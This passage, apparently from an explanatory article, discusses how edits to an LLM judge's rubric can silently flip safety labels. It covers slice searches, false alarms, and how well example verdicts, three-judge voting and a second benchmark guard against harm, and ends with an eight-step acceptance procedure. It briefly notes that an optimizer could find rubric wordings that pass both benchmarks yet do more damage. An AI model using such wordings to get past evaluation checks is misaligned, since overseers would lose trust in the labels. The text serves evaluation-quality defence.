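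People can help form the groups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to select errors in detecting toxic comments, and an annotator judged whether they belonged to the same pattern. On several groups, this method came close to the accuracy possible with full information while using 2% to 10% of the available answers about which errors belonged. A reviewer can read 61 flips in an afternoon without it, but it could save a lot of work on a run of 100,000 comparisons, where a 5% flip rate produces 5,000 flips.

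Searches of this kind will almost always find something. With 20 yes-or-no features of a request, there are 9,120 groups defined by three of them, such as long requests in the first person that mention no age. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 91 of these by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports that one such search found a group, defined by three input features, with a 93% error rate, but it treats such groups as candidates that still need confirmation. The reviewer should write new pairs that fit the group's description and check whether they flip too.

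### Safeguards that ignore the topic

Adding a general safeguard to the judge takes less effort than running these tests. Ding and colleagues tested three such safeguards, and the table shows by how many points Qwen3-14B's harmful rubrics still lowered target agreement with each one.

| Benchmark–target pair | No safeguard | Example verdicts | Vote of three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
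| SafeRLHF-RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Ultra-Real | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Ultra-Creative | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

For the example verdicts, the researchers added two or four comparisons to the judge's instructions, labeled as the original rubric intended. The table reports whichever number of examples worked better, yet shows almost no benefit. With Gemma-3-27B as the judge, two examples lowered agreement on Ultra-Real's target from 58.3% to 51.2%, while four examples raised agreement on SafeRLHF-RMB's target from 60.5% to 67.8%.

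None of the examples came from the target domain, so they could not conflict with the rubric on the requests where it did harm. An example showing a pharmacist's verdict on a dose question might counteract the dose clause more effectively, but a team that knew it needed such an example would do better to fix the clause.

Voting helps when judges make different mistakes. Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 all use the same harmful rubric. If it includes an instruction to prefer a referral, all three models' margins shift towards the referral, and their mistakes tend to go the same way.

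Voting can even strengthen such a shift. Suppose three judges label a dose pair correctly under the old rubric, and the new clause gives each one a 60% chance of flipping. If they flip independently, the probability that at least two do so is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65%

If the judges always flip on the same pairs, the rate stays at 60%. If each judge had a 30% chance of flipping, independent voting would lower the rate to 22%. Independent voting therefore lowers the flip rate when the clause usually leaves a judge's verdict unchanged, and raises it slightly when the clause usually changes the verdict.

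The results for SafeRLHF-RMB fit this account. Under the harmful rubric, the three judges agreed with the target's reference labels on 54.7%, 60.5% and 54.3% of pairs. Their majority vote agreed on 56.9%, less than the best single judge. If their mistakes had been independent, the vote would have reached almost 60%, still far below the 82.6% that Qwen3-14B alone reached under the original rubric.

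The voting column compares three judges under the new rubric with one judge under the old, so its remaining losses are hard to interpret exactly. Part of the improvement on Ultra-Real may come from adding other models. A fair comparison would use the three-judge vote under both rubrics.

Adding a second benchmark helped more, except for SafeRLHF-RMB, where the harm was greatest. From the rubrics their search had already tried, the researchers selected among those that also passed on another dataset. For SafeRLHF-RMB, this was the safety part of RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. The selected rubric passed both benchmarks, raising Qwen3-14B's agreement on the RewardBench data from 86.9% to 89.2%, but it still lowered agreement on the target by 27.9 points.

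These tests may also overstate how much a second benchmark protects, because the researchers didn't repeat the search with both benchmarks in place. A person or optimizer able to test against both might find wordings that pass both and do more damage. For a narrow clause, the protection depends mainly on whether the second benchmark has enough pairs on the topic, so if the clause is about doses, adding a second general benchmark doesn't help when neither has dose questions.

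### A short acceptance procedure

The following procedure fits an edit with a handful of changed sentences. The numbers assume a background flip rate of about 5%.

1. Mark every changed sentence that applies to only some requests, and write down its condition. The person proposing the edit also writes the expected labels for a few pairs before running the judge.
2. For each condition, collect at least 50 pairs whose responses differ in the way the clause is about, and some pairs on neighbouring topics. Prepare a broader screen with at least 20 pairs per topic, drawn from the data the judge will label.
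3. Run the old rubric, a harmless rewording of it and the new rubric on all of these pairs and on the usual benchmark. Use the judge that will do the real labelling.
4. List the flips. Investigate any topic with 7 or more flips in 20 pairs, or 11 in 50, and raise these thresholds where the harmless rewording also causes many flips. Check whether the flips go mainly in one direction, both within each topic and overall.
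5. On each topic that stands out, remove the changed sentences one at a time, then add each one alone to the old rubric.
6. Give the flipped pairs to suitable people who don't know which rubric produced which label. Aim for about 40 flips on a topic that matters. If the clause is meant to override ordinary preferences, ask whoever is responsible for the policy to approve the changes in labels.
7. Accept the clause if these people favour the new labels or approve the change. Otherwise, remove or rewrite it and run the tests again on new pairs.
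8. Keep the last fully checked rubric and compare later edits with it too. Repeat the tests when the judge changes, or when the team starts labelling a different kind of data.
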